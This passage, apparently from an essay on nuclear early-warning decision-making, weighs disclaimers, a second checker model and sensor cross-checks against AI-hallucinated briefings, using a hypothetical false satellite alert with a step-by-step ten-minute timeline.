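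Warnings can also make people more sceptical in general without protecting them from a particular falsehood. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes in its review of earlier experiments. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which tested 1,223 people, an advance warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article. A disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the false claims reduced the article's influence, and only the correction and advance warning together eliminated it. To correct a false alert, somebody would first have to discover that the intercept does not exist and then tell the officer.

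Warning cues beside an AI's recommendations improved doctors' diagnoses, so a warning beside only the doubtful recommendations may be more useful than the same warning under every one.

The main drawback is habituation. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect with long use, and each of their participants saw it only four times. If each of NORAD's many routine conferences in 1980 had come with a generated briefing and the same disclaimer, officers would probably have stopped reading the disclaimer within days. The researchers suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high, but that requires knowing when the model is likely to be wrong.

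### A second model as checker

A second model can compare a briefing with the sensor log in seconds and flag any mismatches. This could catch copying errors and some invented facts while the officer does something else.

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model invents a fact in 10 of every 100 briefings, and the second normally catches 90 per cent of invented facts. Only one briefing with an invented fact would get through. But if the second model has similar training and accepts the same inventions, it might catch only 40 per cent, and six would get through. Models can share mistakes in this way, as the four AI image detectors tended to do.

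A model given only the briefing and the alarm cannot discover that the alarm is false, so its agreement only restates the alarm. People don't always realize this. In interviews for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one student treated agreement between different AI answers as a form of checking. Others opened the cited papers or redid the calculations, which is a much better way to check.

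A second model is safest with a narrow job, such as checking that every number in the briefing appears in the log and that every cited document exists. Ordinary software can do much of this without hallucinating. Giving the model a broader job could also weaken the human checker. MIT News describes research in which people who used AI to check facts became worse at checking them without it, although the researchers think it matters whether the AI coaches people or they come to depend on it.

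### One alert with ten minutes to decide

In a hypothetical case, a satellite detects sunlight on clouds and reports it as three launches from a missile base. Thirty seconds later, a model generates a briefing with a map of the missiles' supposed paths. The briefing cites a numbered intercept, invented by the model, in which the base receives an order to fire. The officer on duty has ten minutes to tell commanders whether the threat is real, and ground radar should be able to see any missiles after seven minutes.

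The officer has two colleagues, so the three of them can do some of the work at the same time. These timings are guesses, but the order of the steps matters more than the exact seconds.

| Minutes | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | The officer records a probability from the satellite display | 1% |
| ½ to 2 | The officer examines the raw infrared image | Unclear |
| ½ to 7 | A colleague asks about tests and equipment faults, then calls the agency that would hold the intercept | No known test or fault; the agency cannot find the intercept but is still looking |
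| 2 to 3 | The officer reads the briefing, starting with statements marked as coming from a sensor or document | The intercept is the only new evidence offered |
| 2 to 3 | Software compares the briefing with the satellite log | The numbers match |
| 7 to 8 | Another colleague reads the radar directly | No missiles |
| 8 to 9 | The officer records a new probability and reports it | About 0.05% |

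Most of the safeguards fit into the ten minutes. Reading a set of arguments for and against would take perhaps another minute, and the officer could do it while waiting for radar. A disclaimer would take no noticeable time but probably would not change much. Training has to happen months earlier. Tracing the intercept's full history could take hours, so the officer should report the intercept as unconfirmed and give it almost no weight.

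The matching numbers could easily mislead a tired crew. They match because the model copied the satellite's report correctly, which it would also have done during a false alarm. Verifying the alert depends mostly on the radar, as it depended on the real sensors in 1979.

The same steps have to work in a real attack. If radar showed three missiles at minute seven, the probability of an attack would rise to about 90 per cent, and the officer should report it without waiting for the agency to find the intercept, because waiting would waste the remaining time.

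Radar might also provide no useful data until minute twelve, because of the base's location or the type of missile. The officer would then have to report that the alarm came from a single satellite, that it had about a 1 per cent chance of being real, and that nobody had confirmed the launch order. Commanders could keep watching the radar and take precautions that are easy to reverse.
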